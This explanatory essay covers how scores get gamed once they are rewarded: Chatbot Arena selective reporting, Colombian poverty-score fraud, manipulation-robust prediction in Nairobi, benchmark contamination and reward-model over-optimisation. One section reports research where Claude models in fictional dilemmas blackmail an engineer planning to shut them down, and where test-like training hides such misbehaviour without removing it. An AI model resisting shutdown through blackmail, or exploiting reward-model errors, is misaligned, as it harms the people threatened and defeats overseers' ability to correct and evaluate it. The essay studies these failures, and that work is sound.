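Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model and a public ranking that developers care about a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

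To see how much chance could affect the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above their true score on average.

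Meta's versions probably weren't identical, so Meta could have gained more than that, and some of the gain would have been real. It's hard to say how much more. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The test with identical copies is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the simulation was set up.

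### Colombia's poverty score

People do manipulate poverty measures once money depends on them. In the 1990s Colombia began to score families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using their answers to questions about housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

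Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview alone made them eligible, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around local elections. The central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it.

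Neither a recession nor better targeting of poor neighbourhoods would produce a sudden jump at exactly 47, though either might have lowered scores. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which the answers didn't affect anyone's benefits, and found no jump in any of them.

Most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had mainly changed the answers, which the software then used to calculate the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet they all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to other people's, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey.

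The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which suggests that politicians were using the scores to win votes. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. They point out that the harm to society depends on how needy these people were. For its next census of the poor, which started in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret.

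An audit that only recalculated the scores from the answers would have missed most of the cheating. The household surveys revealed it because they measured the same things when nothing depended on the answers.

### A rule that expects manipulation

Keeping a formula secret is risky because people may work it out. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to learn how a phone-based lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried to design a rule that would still work after everyone had seen it.

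The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks they paid participants regardless of what they did, to record their normal behaviour. In others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change it. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw the exact rule for earning this reward and others didn't.

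The team's model of manipulation is simple. Say that a person would normally send x₀ texts a week, that the rule pays β cents per text on top of a fixed amount α, and that changing the number to x costs the person ½c(x − x₀)² in effort. The person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c

A standard rule sets α and β to predict income from x₀. The manipulation-robust rule predicts income from the behaviour that the rule itself will cause, so it minimises the average of

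(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

where y is the payment the person should get.

High earners in the sample sent fewer texts, other things equal, so the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text. The team estimated c at about 0.035 for texts, so a typical person who saw this rule should send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which should reduce texts by about three a week. The robust rule relied mainly on outgoing calls, which are harder to manipulate.

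If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could correct for it by changing α. But some people found it about twice as easy as others to change their behaviour, so the number of texts came to depend on skill at gaming the rule as well as on income. Here is the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the traits that the team tried to predict:

| | Rule kept secret | Rule shown to participants |
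|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule made its errors 23% larger. When the robust rule was revealed, its errors were 9.3% larger than the standard rule's were when it was secret. Among people who saw the rules, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the traits together (p = 0.02), but not for income alone (p = 0.50).

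Neither rule was accurate to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the average payment was about as large as the typical error. The experiment is good evidence that people will game a rule they can see and that a designer can plan for this, but it isn't good evidence that phone data could identify the poor in Nairobi.

Many companies retrain their models whenever people's behaviour changes. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining never produced a stable rule. The rule kept switching between relying heavily on an easily manipulated behaviour and largely ignoring it. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, then failed when people responded to it. The team chose this simulation to show a severe case, and in other cases retraining does converge.

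### Training towards the benchmark

An AI developer can raise a score more directly than a participant in Nairobi could, by training the model on the test. This often happens by accident, because benchmark questions and answers end up on the web pages that developers collect for training. Researchers call it contamination. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would get a share p of the other questions right, its score is

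m + (1 − m)p

A model that has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's answers and gets 60% of the other questions right scores 68%. A weaker model that has memorised two-fifths of the answers and gets 55% of the other questions right scores 73%, so it ranks higher.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to memorise, but some of its users' prompts recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that reached Cohere's models, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company with models on the site sees many of these prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

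Singh and colleagues measured how much Arena data help by training three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. For ArenaHard, another AI model judged whether each answer was better than one from Llama 3.1 8B.

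| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. That may be right, but MMLU is a poor test of it, because practice at answering people's questions could make a model much more helpful without teaching it new facts. A better test would have people who don't use the Arena compare the three copies on their own work.

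### Good behaviour on the test and elsewhere

Safety tests allow the same kind of training. Anthropic uses a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model can do something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to reduce this behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved on three such tests:

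| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these explained answers | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

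(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The advice conversations looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the separate audits.

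A developer who trained a model on such dilemmas and looked only at the original tests would think the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this training risky, since it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

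As with the night-light method, the team trained on one task and checked the result on others. But the audits are also automated and only a proxy for behaviour in real use, as Anthropic acknowledges about its audits in related work.

### Private and renewed tests

Keeping benchmark questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but a developer who can submit 27 versions to a secret test can still publish only the highest score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every version submitted and limit how many a company can test at once, perhaps to three. If the versions were identical and the standard error were 11 points, the best of three scores would be about 9 points too high on average, compared with 21 for the best of 27.

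New questions address memorised answers and lucky scores. They help less when a developer has trained for the test's style, because new questions usually share that style. For example, the Arena receives new prompts every day, but training on old ones probably still raises a model's score. Replacing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, much as a new questionnaire can change a country's measured poverty rate.

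A different kind of test offers more protection, as the household surveys did in Colombia and the separate audits did for Claude. That protection lasts only while nobody is rewarded for the result. If a company tried 50 training methods and kept the one with the best audit score, that score would also be partly luck, and the company would need another test.

### When a higher score still means a better model

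Rewarding a proxy can improve the target. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan work, gives the example of an exam that makes students study. Their scores rise because they have learned more, so nobody should want to prevent the increase.

Suppose a government gave bonuses to mayors whose districts became brighter at night. Mayors could earn the bonus by connecting homes to the electricity grid, which would also raise welfare, or by lighting empty fields all night, which would not. The bonus would do some good as long as connecting homes was the cheaper way to add light.

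The general capability behind most AI benchmark scores probably also helps with useful work, so a developer who raises it will improve both. But capability tends to get harder to improve. Suppose a developer has ten weeks. The first week of work on capability adds 5 points to both the score and the model's usefulness, and the next four weeks add 4, 3, 2 and 1. A week spent on the test's format adds 2.5 points to the score and nothing to usefulness. A developer who cares only about the score will work on capability for three weeks and then switch to the format. Usefulness rises by 12 points in those three weeks and then stops, while the score rises by 29.5 over all ten. Both rise equally during the first three weeks, so comparing them then would not reveal the later gap.

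The target can also get worse as the proxy improves, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is a particular concern with reward models (also called preference models), which learn from people's judgements to rate answers. Developers use these ratings to train other models. A reward model makes mistakes, and a system that searches hard for highly rated answers will tend to find ones that were mistakenly rated too high.

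Here is an invented example. The quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model rates nearly all of them perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its rating, and those answers are only of average quality. A developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest rating:

| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer uses the trick | Average quality of the chosen answer |
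|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The average rating rises with each row, but quality peaks and then falls back to that of a random answer. On randomly chosen answers, the r² between rating and quality would be 0.91, so this reward model would look excellent in an ordinary accuracy check. People would have to grade the answers it rates highest to discover the problem. If its errors instead followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, generating more answers would keep raising quality, though quality would rise less than the rating.

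Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem with a real preference model. They trained a model on test-like dilemmas after another AI model had removed every example in which the assistant misbehaved, and this brought misbehaviour down to 15%. When they instead chose examples by the preference model's score, the result was worse. They think the preference model was a poor judge of how an AI should act in these situations. The result is therefore a clear case of a misleading proxy, but it is weaker evidence of over-optimisation because they did not report whether a less strict filter would have done better.
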